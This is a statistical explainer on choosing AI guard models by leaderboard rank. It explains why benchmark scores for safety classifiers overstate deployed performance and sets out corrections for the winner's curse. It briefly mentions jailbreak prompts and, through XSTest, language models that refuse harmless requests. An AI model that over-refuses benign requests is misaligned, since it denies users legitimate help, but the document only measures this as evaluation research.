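# Choosing guard models by leaderboard rank: how far benchmark scores overstate deployed performance

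## Guard models, their leaderboards and picking a winner per category

A guard model, which some vendors call a guardrail model, is a classifier that labels the prompts going into an AI system, or the responses coming out of it, as safe or unsafe. Many guards also name a harm category, such as self-harm or threats. IBM, NVIDIA, Meta, Google and Alibaba all publish guards that anyone can download. A developer who needs one for a chatbot can choose quickly by taking the guard with the highest score on public benchmarks, or the one with the highest score in each harm category. These scores tend to overstate how well a guard will perform on live traffic, for several separate reasons.

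### What a guard takes in and gives back

An input guard screens the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, and an output guard screens the main model's response before it reaches the user. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, input guards are mainly for stopping jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and attempts to extract personal data, and blocking a prompt early also saves the cost of running the main model. Output guards matter most when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. Some products use only one type of guard, and a single guard can often judge both the prompt and the response in one call.

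NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a current guard model with 4 billion parameters. The model takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a response and a safety policy written by the developer. It returns a label for the prompt, another for the response if there is one, and, on request, a list of violated categories. If a user asks how to steal money and the chatbot declines, the expected output is "unsafe" for the prompt, "safe" for the response, and the category "Illegal Activity".

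Vendors use different categories. White Circle, which sells moderation models, compared several category lists when it built its own 17-category benchmark, *CircleGuardBench*. In its comparison, Meta's Llama Guard has categories for privacy violations, defamation and intellectual property, while OpenAI's and Google's moderation services have none of the three.

### The basic measures

Every common score for a guard model is calculated from four counts. The table below gives these counts for Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested on 79,331 items. The figures are percentages of all items and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

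| | Guard flags the item | Guard passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 46.0 (caught) | 8.8 (missed) |
| Safe items | 20.9 (wrongly flagged) | 24.4 (correctly passed) |

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are unsafe: 46.0 + 8.8, or about 55%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 46.0 / (46.0 + 8.8), or 84%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags: 20.9 / (20.9 + 24.4), or 46%.
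- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe: 46.0 / (46.0 + 20.9), or 69%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.76.

Qwen Guard had the highest recall of the 14 guards in that comparison, but it also wrongly flagged 46% of the safe items, which shows how little recall means by itself. The rate on ordinary chatbot traffic could be different, because all the safe items came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text passages scored for toxicity by an automated tool.

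F1 only partly avoids that problem. A guard that flagged every item in this test set would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence, giving an F1 of about 0.71, not far below Qwen Guard's 0.76. On a test set where 7% of items are unsafe, flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.13. Precision and F1 therefore change with prevalence even when the guard's behaviour on safe and unsafe items stays the same, whereas recall and the false positive rate do not.

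### How GuardBench ranks guards

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is intended as a standard test for guard models and contains 40 datasets. Bassani and Sanchez looked at more than 100 safety datasets and kept 35, all in English, leaving out social media posts and any dataset whose labels came from automated tools. They added five of their own. Four are machine translations of about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and the fifth holds about 22,000 responses that an uncensored model wrote to unsafe prompts.

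GuardBench's datasets range from 40 items to more than 30,000. Many contain only unsafe items, so Bassani and Sanchez could report only recall on them. They could not map the datasets' different harm categories onto one list, so they reduced every label to safe or unsafe, and GuardBench therefore has no category winners.

The public GuardBench leaderboard compresses this further by ranking guards on the plain average of six F1 scores: English prompts, English responses, and the four translated prompt sets. Five of the six columns therefore use essentially the same pool of prompts in five languages, and the average leaves out the multi-turn conversations in the full benchmark. The choice of columns affects the ranking. MD-Judge, a guard from OpenSafetyLab, comes second on English responses with 85.9 but eleventh overall, because it scores between 66 and 72 on the translated prompts. A developer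 with an English-only product would have reason to rank it much higher than the leaderboard does.

IBM's Granite Guardian models take the top four places, with averages from 86.4 down to 84.3. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM held six of the top ten places and presented the scores as results across all 40 datasets. It also described GuardBench as measuring how well guards detect hallucinated content and jailbreak attempts. An IBM product page, *Granite trust, safety and security*, repeats both the six places and that description. But Bassani and Sanchez excluded jailbreak datasets, keeping only the plain unsafe prompts from them, and none of their 40 datasets tests for hallucination. The rank is real, but the product page would lead readers to expect that it covers jailbreak and hallucination detection.

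### How Artificial Analysis ranks guards

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and it ranks several of NVIDIA's guards. It says that it did the analysis independently, as it normally does, and that the article is not a full benchmark launch. The headline score is the equally weighted average of a guard's F1 scores on three datasets.

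| Dataset | Items used | Share of items | Share of score | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 23% | one third | Mostly synthetic |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 70% | one third | Real users of a public chatbot |
| XSTest | 450 | 6% | one third | Written by hand |

Artificial Analysis weighted the test sets equally so that ToxicChat, by far the largest, would not dominate. As a result, XSTest's 450 prompts, out of 7,232 in total, determine a third of the score. Suppose a guard catches 170 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 25 of its 250 safe ones, for an F1 of 0.86. If it missed ten more unsafe prompts, its F1 on XSTest would fall to 0.83 and its overall average would fall by about one point, which is more than the gap between first and second place on GuardBench.

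The three datasets also had different purposes. Röttger and colleagues made *XSTest* (2023) to find language models that refuse harmless requests because of a suspicious word, such as a question about how to "blow up a balloon". They did not make it to rank guards. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of the three that samples actual traffic, using real queries to an open-source chatbot. Only about 7% of its prompts are toxic, so its F1 depends heavily on some 360 items.

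*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardTest together with a guard model, also called WildGuard. The benchmark is a test split of the synthetic data that supplied much of the model's training set, and Artificial Analysis includes the model in its ranking on that benchmark. Three people labelled each item. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rao and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote, so a fair number of the "correct" answers had a dissenting annotator.

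Artificial Analysis also scored only prompts, not responses, so its ranking is not direct evidence about output guards. For guards that expect the user to supply a safety policy, including Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, it had to write the policy itself. A leaderboard score therefore measures a model together with its prompt, and changing the prompt can change the score a good deal. When Bassani and Sanchez gave Mistral 7B, a general-purpose language model, the policy text of MD-Judge instead of Mistral's standard moderation prompt, its F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.42 to 0.67.

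### Picking a winner in each category

Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best and that, for high-stakes products, recall on domain-specific harms matters more than overall F1. *PolyGuard* tested 19 guards on data from eight domains, including finance and law, and found that many scored very differently from one risk category to the next. Harsh and colleagues compared 14 guards and also found different winners in different categories. These results could easily lead developers to use several guards, each for the category in which it scored best.

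The rule for picking a winner per category is to score every candidate guard on each harm category of one shared test set, choose the guard with the highest score in each category (the category winner), and expect it to get that same score in use.

Mozilla.ai, which maintains a registry of guard scores for developers choosing between guards, treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software all match. Its documentation page, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, also provides a field for marking guards that were trained on the dataset. Category labels are harder to match than safe/unsafe labels. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces another guard, compares guards only on broad yes-or-no detection, on the grounds that incompatible category definitions make finer comparison unreliable.

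Harsh and colleagues, like many benchmark builders, assign categories only to unsafe items, so their category scores are recalls. A guard that flagged everything would win every category. Anyone who applies the rule to such scores therefore needs a separate limit on the false positive rate, and has to estimate that limit as well.

### Splitting the gap

Three quantities are enough to describe what can go wrong with the rule. Let S be the category winner's measured score on the benchmark. Let B be its true score on the benchmark population, the hypothetical unlimited supply of items from which the test items are treated as a random sample. Let D be its score in deployment, on the same metric. Then

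S − D = (S − B) + (B − D).

This decomposition is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any guard and any metric. A hypothetical guard has a measured recall (S) of 0.90, a true recall on the benchmark population (B) of 0.86 and a recall on live traffic (D) of 0.70. Its total gap, S − D, is 0.20, of which S − B is 0.04 and B − D is 0.16.

S − B depends on the particular test items. Luck contributes to it, because the guard with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been tested on items that happened to suit it. So does adaptive overfitting, which occurs when developers base later models or choices on earlier results on the same test set. The opportunity exists, since NVIDIA's model card reports its new guard's scores on XSTest and WildGuard's test set, two of the three sets in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Reporting a score is not evidence of tuning to it, though. Memorised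 test items also inflate S − B, since a guard trained on the answers does better on those items than on the rest of the population.

B − D reflects differences between the benchmark population and the deployment. Live traffic may have different topics, languages or styles of attack (distribution shift). The labels may also differ. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks about supplements to lower cholesterol. The prompt would be unsafe under the guard's default policy but safe under a developer's policy that permits general health advice. B − D can be negative if live traffic is easier than the benchmark.

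Training on the same source as the test affects the other part of the gap, though it is easily confused with memorising the test. Bassani and Sanchez marked the guards that had trained on a dataset's official training portion. The two that had done so for ToxicChat each had an F1 score of 0.82 on it, while the best guard without that training reached 0.68. Neither needed to have seen a test item, because training had taught them what ToxicChat's prompts look like and how its annotators label them, which raises B itself. The advantage is real for a deployment whose users write like ToxicChat's users. Elsewhere it may vanish, and B − D then grows because B has risen and D has not. For example, one of the two, the small model Toxic Chat T5, caught only 30% of the unsafe prompts from HarmBench, another dataset in the collection, while Llama Guard 2 caught 81%.

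The split has a precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known benchmarks and divided the change in each model's score into three parts. Their "adaptivity gap" corresponds to S − B and their "distribution gap" to B − D. The third part, the "generalization gap", is the sampling error of the new test set, which also arises here when a developer estimates D from a finite number of labelled conversations. They noted that it is unclear how to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model, so they tested many.

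Leaderboards show developers only S. A developer can estimate B, and therefore S − B, by testing the guard model on fresh items from the benchmark's own source, labelled in the same way, but this doesn't measure B − D. Testing on a labelled sample of live traffic gives an estimate of D, and therefore of the total gap S − D, but doesn't show how much of that gap comes from S − B and how much from B − D.

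## How sampling luck inflates the winner's score

Suppose a developer scores several guards once, on a benchmark that none of their makers has seen, so no guard has been trained or tuned on its items. Luck will still tend to raise the highest measured score above that guard's true score. The expected size of this excess is called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that keeping a benchmark secret does not remove it, because it comes from sampling noise alone.

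### Why the highest score is too high on average

Suppose two guard models each catch 80% of the unsafe items in the benchmark population, and on any one test each is equally likely to score 78% or 82%, independently of the other. Each guard's score averages 80% over many tests, so each score is unbiased. But the higher of the two scores is 78% only when both guards score low, which happens one time in four, so the higher score averages 0.75 × 82 + 0.25 × 78 = 81%. Both guards have a true recall of 80%, so the winning score is one percentage point too high on average.

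The same thing happens with any number of guards, equal or not. Let Bᵢ be the true score of guard i and Sᵢ its measured score, which is unbiased. Let w be the guard with the highest measured score and t the guard with the highest true score. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) rests on two inequalities:

S_w − B_w ≥ S_w − B_t ≥ S_t − B_t.

The left inequality holds because no guard has a higher true score than t, and the right because no guard has a higher measured score than w. The test items don't affect which guard is t, so S_t − B_t averages zero over repeated tests. The average of S_w − B_w therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only if a truly best guard gets the top score every time. The proof does not assume that the guards' errors are independent or follow any particular distribution.

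Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it, on average, to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions. If an item is worth the same to every bidder and the highest estimate wins, "winning and having the largest error are the same event" (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026).

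A developer who has only the scores, all from the same items, usually has no better option than the top guard, so neither name means that the choice was wrong. The mistake is to expect the same score again. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision.

### How large the excess can be

The size of the excess depends on how noisy each score is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a benchmark population. If a guard catches a share p of the unsafe items in that population, the result on one item (1 if caught, 0 if missed) has variance p(1 − p). The recall measured on n independently drawn items then has a standard error of

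SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose k guards have the same true recall, and the sampling errors in their measured recall are independent and roughly normal. The winner's measured recall then exceeds its true recall by m_k × SE on average, where m_k is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest draw is below x only if all k draws are, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The mean of this distribution, m_k, is 0.56 for two guards, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.70 for fourteen.

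The table shows the result in percentage points for guards with a true recall of 80%.

| Unsafe items in the category | Standard error of one score | Winner's excess, 4 equal guards | Winner's excess, 14 equal guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 591 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The number of items affects the excess more than the number of guards does. Going from 4 guards to 14 raises the excess by about two thirds, while going from 20,000 items to 173 multiplies it by almost eleven. Halving the excess takes four times as many items.

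Xu and colleagues estimated the excess on 14 real benchmarks for language models and agents, none of them for guards. The estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was above one point on seven benchmarks. The largest was for a set of 50 instruction-following tasks with 81 competing models, and the smallest was for a benchmark with 988 tasks and 63 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

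The standard error formula assumes that items are drawn independently, but many benchmarks include groups of related items. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages. Allowing for the grouping raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.9 to 1.6 points. The GuardBench leaderboard has the same structure because it includes translated prompts. The formula also doesn't apply directly to F1, which is not an average over items.

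### Correlated errors and real gaps

The figures in the table are close to a worst case, because real guards are neither independent nor equal.

If the two guards that score 78% or 82% always scored high together or low together, the higher score would be 82% half the time and 78% half the time. It would average 80%, and the excess would disappear, because luck that raises every guard's score equally does not affect which one wins. If the sampling errors in their scores have correlation ρ for every pair of guards, the expected excess for equally good guards becomes m_k × SE × √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the excess by about 30%.

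Some positive correlation is likely, since two guards will often miss the same oddly worded threat. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three guards' verdicts on the same model outputs using Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version of kappa. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, and each had a kappa of just under 0.5 with ShieldGemma. These figures pool safe and unsafe outputs, so they can't be used directly as ρ, but they are well above the zero expected from independent verdicts. The correlation may also be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and most current guards are fine-tuned language models.

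Real differences between guards also shrink the excess. A guard that is far ahead of the rest wins almost every time, whether or not it is lucky, so its score is almost unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced, but an error in the simulation made the excess shrink too quickly as the gaps widened. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* puts the excess at 0.85 standard errors when there is no gap between the options. With gaps of one standard error, the excess is 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22, and the best option comes first only 73% of the time. With gaps of two, the excess is 0.21.

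### Self-harm and health in a comparison of 14 guards

Harsh and colleagues compared guards on items from four public datasets. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 85% of the items. Most of the rest came from BeaverTails, which has human labels, and 257 came from two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The researchers divided the unsafe items into eight categories of very different sizes, and three guards won all eight between them.

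| Category | Items listed | Category winner (recall, %) | Runner-up (recall, %) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 23,345 | EthicalEye (89.5) | PoliteGuard (84.0) | 5.5 |
| Threats | 17,187 | Qwen Guard (72.6) | MD-Judge (67.6) | 5.0 |
| Hate speech | 13,697 | Qwen Guard (89.2) | WildGuard (81.1) | 8.1 |
| Sexual content | 11,084 | Qwen Guard (89.1) | Nemotron Safety (83.0) | 6.1 |
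| Violence | 6,703 | MD-Judge (98.9) | Qwen Guard (98.0) | 0.9 |
| Profanity | 5,600 | EthicalEye (92.3) | Nemotron Safety (85.0) | 7.3 |
| Health misinformation | 591 | MD-Judge (85.6) | Qwen Guard (82.2) | 3.4 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 173 | MD-Judge (99.4) | Qwen Guard (97.7) | 1.7 |

The category item counts add up to 78,380, although the test set has only 43,393 unsafe items. Some items may belong to several categories, but Harsh and colleagues do not explain the difference. The counts for the two smallest categories, 173 and 591, do fit the published scores, because in each category 13 of the 14 recalls correspond to a whole number of caught items. This check doesn't work for the larger categories, where a recall rounded to three decimals fits almost any count, so only 173 and 591 can safely be used as exact sample sizes.

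On the self-harm items, MD-Judge caught 172 of 173 and Qwen Guard caught 169, so MD-Judge's lead of 1.7 points comes from three items. The standard error is about 1.1 points for Qwen Guard and 0.6 for MD-Judge. If the two guards' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.1² + 0.6²), or about 1.3 points. The lead is 1.4 times that, below the 1.96 that the usual 5% significance test requires.

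Both guards were tested on the same items, so a better test uses only the items on which they disagreed. MD-Judge missed one item and Qwen Guard missed four. If Qwen Guard also missed MD-Judge's item, the guards disagreed on three items, all in MD-Judge's favour. Two equally good guards would produce a split at least that lopsided 25% of the time. If Qwen Guard caught that item, the split was four to one, and the figure is 38%. In either case, chance could explain MD-Judge's lead.

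The simple standard error is also unreliable this close to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on it are too narrow for small test sets and can extend past 100%. The paper recommends calculating intervals separately for each sub-task of a large benchmark, using the Wilson method or a Bayesian one. For MD-Judge's 172 out of 173, the usual 95% interval runs from 98.3% to 100.6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.8% to 99.9%. MD-Judge missed 0.6% of the self-harm items, but the Wilson interval allows a true miss rate of up to 3.2%, more than five times as high.

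That interval does not account for MD-Judge having come first. WildGuard and ShieldGemma tied for third place with 166 items each. If the top four guards all had the same true recall, equal to their average of 97.3%, and independent errors, the winner's score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Misses of 1, 4, 7 and 7 would not be unusual for four such guards, so equal true recall is a realistic possibility.

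In health, MD-Judge caught 506 of 591 items and Qwen Guard caught 486. The standard error is about 1.4 points for MD-Judge and 1.6 for Qwen Guard. If their errors were independent, the 3.4-point lead would be 1.6 standard errors of the difference, again short of 1.96. Here, though, a paired test could give a different result, depending on how many misses the two guards share. MD-Judge missed 85 items and Qwen Guard missed 105. By chance alone, they would share about 15 misses, and the lead would not be significant. If they shared about 50, the lead would just pass the 5% test. That much overlap is plausible given how often guards agree, so the health lead may well be real. But a bare pass would be weak evidence, because the 5% test is meant for two guards chosen in advance and these are the top two of 14.

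The inflation in MD-Judge's health score is probably below one point. The 14 recalls range from 5.6% to 85.6%, so most of the guards had no chance of winning, and the 2.8 points given earlier for 14 equal guards is far too high. If the true gaps between the leading guards were as wide as the measured ones, the inflation would be about 0.2 points, based on Smith and Winkler's corrected figures. If MD-Judge and Qwen Guard were truly equal and no other guard was close, the inflation would be 0.56 × 1.6, or about 0.9 points. Correlated errors would lower both figures.

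Sampling luck matters much less in a category with 20,000 unsafe items, where the standard error is only about 0.3 points. The exact sizes of the large categories are uncertain, but even 5,000 items would give a standard error of about 0.6 points for Qwen Guard's recall on threats. Leads of five to eight points are far larger than that. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found similarly clear gaps in paired tests of guards on large test sets. Of 30 pairs, 29 differed with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. On one set, a new classifier was right on 1,962 items that WildGuard got wrong, and wrong on only 130 that WildGuard got right. If a guard with a lead like that performs worse than expected in deployment, the cause is almost certainly something other than sampling luck.

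### Why averaging over categories does not help

A developer who uses the top-scoring guard model in each category might average the eight winning scores to predict overall recall. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, the unweighted average is 89.6%, against 85.4% for Qwen Guard used in all eight categories. Averaging does not cancel out the luck in the winning scores, because each was chosen for being the highest in its category.

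Averaging across the eight categories would largely cancel the errors of a guard chosen in advance, because each error has an expected value of zero and some would be positive and others negative. For category winners, the inequality proved earlier applies in every category, so each expected error is zero or positive. The expected error of the average is the average of these eight values, so none can offset another. This holds even if the categories share items, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Adding categories makes the average more stable, but its expected value is still too high.

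Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, analysed a problem with the same structure. In their example, each of two methods of teaching mathematics is better in some school districts. A study picks the method with the higher test scores in each district and averages those scores to predict the national result. They showed that this prediction is biased upwards, because the bias is positive in every district where the two methods' results overlap.

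Choosing a winner per category can inflate scores more than choosing one guard overall. Suppose that four guards all have a true recall of 80% with independent errors, and that a benchmark has eight categories of 500 unsafe items each. Each category winner's score is then about 1.8 points too high on average, and so is the mean of the eight. A developer who picked one guard by its recall on all 4,000 items would overestimate its recall by only 0.65 points on average. The per-category overestimate is √8, or about 2.8, times as large because each category has an eighth of the items.

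In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, luck explains little of the 4.2-point gain from using several guards. About 3.5 points come from EthicalEye's wins in harassment and profanity, two of the large categories. Those wins are for recall alone, however, and EthicalEye also wrongly flagged 48% of the safe items. Luck could largely account for the gains in self-harm and health, but together they add only about 0.6 points.

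## Statistical corrections for having picked the winner

A developer who has picked a category winner can estimate how much luck added to its score and subtract that amount, or widen the margin of error to allow for it. Most of these methods need item-level results (which guard caught which item), and published tables rarely include them. Harsh and colleagues, for example, give 14 recalls for each harm category but no item-level results.

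| Method | What it gives | Needs item-level results? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | An unbiased score for the chosen guard | Yes |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | A corrected score | Yes |
| Empirical-Bayes shrinkage | A corrected score | No |
| Conditional and hybrid intervals | A range for the winner's true score | Yes, unless the guards' errors are independent |
| Zoom correction | A range for the winner's true score, and a list of guards that could be the best | No |
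| Rank confidence sets | A range for a guard's true rank | Yes, unless the guards' errors are independent |

### Choosing on one half of the items and scoring on the other

The simplest correction is to choose the guard and score it on different items. The developer divides the benchmark at random into two halves, picks the guard with the highest recall on one half, and reports that guard's recall on the other. Luck on the first half cannot affect the second, so the reported score is unbiased for any number of guards, however correlated their errors are. The method assumes only that the items are independent, so if a benchmark contains the same prompt in several languages, all the versions have to go into the same half.

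Splitting the data makes the estimates less precise. For the 591 health items, it would raise the standard error of MD-Judge's recall from 1.4 to 2.0 points. The developer would also be more likely to pick a worse guard, because the choice would rest on half the evidence. The self-harm category is too small to split usefully. MD-Judge missed one of its 173 items, so it would have a perfect score on one half, and which half would depend on chance.

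A developer can avoid relying on a single split by making many random splits and averaging the drop in the winner's score from the first half to the second. Halving the number of items multiplies the expected excess by about √2, so the developer divides the average drop by √2 before subtracting it from the winner's score on the full benchmark. The correction is still imperfect because the guard that wins on half the items is not always the one that wins on all of them.

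### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

If developers could draw hundreds of new test sets from the benchmark population, they could measure directly how much selection inflates the winner's score. A bootstrap imitates this by drawing new test sets from the items already in the benchmark. Xu and colleagues use the m-out-of-N bootstrap, in which each new test set has m items, fewer than the N in the benchmark.

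1. Draw m items at random from the N, with replacement, keeping every guard's result on each item.
2. Find the guard with the highest score on this resample.
3. Subtract that guard's score on all N items from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this for R resamples, average the differences, and multiply the average by √(m/N).

In symbols, the adjustment is

√(m/N) × (1/R) × Σ (S*_w − S_w),

where the sum runs over the R resamples, w is the top guard in each one, S*_w is its score on that resample and S_w is its score on all N items. The factor √(m/N) compensates for the extra noise in a smaller test set. The developer subtracts the adjustment from the winner's score. The same calculation works for second place or any other rank, so each adjustment belongs to a position on the leaderboard and not to a particular guard. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark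 of 500 items.

The ordinary bootstrap, with m equal to N, gives too small an adjustment when guards are truly tied. If two equally good guards have independent errors, each with a standard error of σ, the winner's score overstates its true performance by 0.56σ on average. But on any one benchmark, luck usually puts one guard ahead, and the bootstrap resamples from data that include this lead. It therefore treats the guards as unequal, which makes the estimated overstatement smaller. The estimate averages only 0.40σ, or 71% of the true figure. This percentage is the same on a larger benchmark, because the accidental lead and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

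Drawing fewer items makes the resamples noisier while the accidental lead stays the same size, so the two guards change places more often, as tied guards should. With 268 items out of 500, the estimate averages 0.46σ, or 81% of the true figure. This agrees well with a simulation by Xu and colleagues of two models with true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, where the correction reduced the average excess in the winner's score by 82%, from 1.23 points to 0.22.

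The method can also subtract too much. When Xu and colleagues widened the gap between the two models to 10 points, the true excess was less than 0.01 points, but the average adjustment was 0.18. A smaller m makes this worse, because the extra noise hides real gaps as well as accidental ones. No rule for choosing m comes with a guarantee. In simulations with 2 to 100 models, setting m to N^0.9 gave errors within 8% of those from the best m, except when all the models were exactly tied. With 100 tied models, the errors were about 50% larger than with the best m.

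The method assumes a fixed pool of models and independent items, but it does not require errors to be normally distributed or independent across models. Xu and colleagues prove that it removes the main part of the bias as N grows if the models fall into groups of exactly equal models with clear gaps between the groups. They call this condition an idealisation.

### How well the bootstrap works

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on the 14 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier. They split each benchmark in half at random 200 times. Each time, they picked the top-scoring model on one half and compared its score there, with and without the correction, with its score on the other half. The uncorrected score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the corrected score by 0.73 points. Each half has only half the items, so the uncorrected error should be smaller on the full benchmarks.

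The method's results varied between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the winner's average error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On a set of 50 instruction-following tasks from LiveBench, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22 points, still a large error. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks with one clear leader, the uncorrected error was only 0.22 points, and the method subtracted 0.63.

A half-split can only compare one noisy score with another, so Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks in which they knew every model's true score. They based these on SWE-bench Verified and gave each task a difficulty shared by all 173 models, so the models' errors were correlated. They then compared four corrections on these benchmarks.

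| Correction | Average error in the winner's score (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical-Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Repeated splitting left the least bias, but its adjustments varied more from one benchmark to the next, so the m-out-of-N bootstrap had the smallest typical error. No method reduced the typical error below 1.5 points. The corrections remove upward bias but not the ordinary sampling error in each winner's score.

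### Adjustments on real leaderboards

The estimates of 0.09 to 3.86 points given earlier for the 14 full benchmarks are the bootstrap's adjustments for first place. The table shows six of them. Xu and colleagues also group models into tiers. For each model, they find the range that covers the middle 80% of its ranks across the resamples. Working down the leaderboard, they add models to a tier as long as the ranges of all its models share at least one rank.

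| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
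| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

The two largest adjustments belong to the only two benchmarks with 50 tasks, although one has 81 models and the other has seven. A small test set can still have a small adjustment. The retail and telecom sets have the same number of tasks and models, but the telecom leader is far enough ahead that luck hardly affects which model ranks first.

Two systems share first place on SWE-bench Verified. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. Each leader's rank ranges from first to sixth, and 13 of the 173 systems are in the leading tier.

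The size of that tier depends on choices that hardly affect the score adjustment. If the ranges cover 95% of the resamples instead of 80%, the tier grows to 24 systems. Xu and colleagues also let all the tasks from one software repository vary together, since these may be easy or hard for the same reasons. The adjustment for first place changed by only 0.04 points, but the leading tier shrank to four systems. Because there are only 12 repositories, they treat this as a stress test rather than a better estimate.

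### Shrinking the winner's score

Empirical-Bayes methods use the scores of all the guards to correct each one. The idea is that a very high score is more likely to contain good luck if few other guards score nearly as high. Efron (2011) proposed correcting for selection with an older result called Tweedie's formula, which *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) sets out. For a guard with measured score S, true score B and normal sampling error with standard error σ, the formula is

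E[B | S] = S + σ² × d/dS log f(S),

where f is the density of measured scores across all guards, and E[B | S] is the average true score of guards that measure S.

The formula follows from differentiating f. If g is the density of true scores, f(S) is the integral of g(B) times the normal density of S around B. Differentiating the normal density with respect to S multiplies it by (B − S)/σ², so the derivative of f is f(S) × (E[B | S] − S)/σ². Dividing by f(S) and rearranging gives the formula. The formula does not contain g, so the developer needs to know only how the measured scores are distributed. Near the top of the range, f usually falls as S rises, so the formula lowers the score.

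Because E[B | S] is an average over all guards with the same measured score, it remains correct for a guard chosen because its score was the highest. The formula requires a good estimate of f, which usually takes many scores. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the formula's use in genetics, where researchers estimate f from results for variants across the whole genome. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely for guards tested on the same items.

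Fourteen recalls are too few to show the shape of f, so a developer has to assume one. If f is normal with mean M and variance V, the slope of log f is −(S − M)/V, and the corrected score is

S − (σ²/V) × (S − M).

Uniform shrinkage moves every score towards the mean by the same proportion. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) contrasts it with Efron's method, which depends on the local shape of the histogram. The calculation for MD-Judge's recall of 85.6% in the health category follows.

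1. The 14 published recalls have a mean of 56.9% and a standard deviation of 25.6 points.
2. MD-Judge's standard error is 1.44 points, so σ²/V is 1.44²/25.6², or 0.0032.
3. MD-Judge is 85.6 − 56.9 = 28.7 points above the mean.
4. The correction is 0.0032 × 28.7, or 0.09 points, which leaves a recall of 85.5%.

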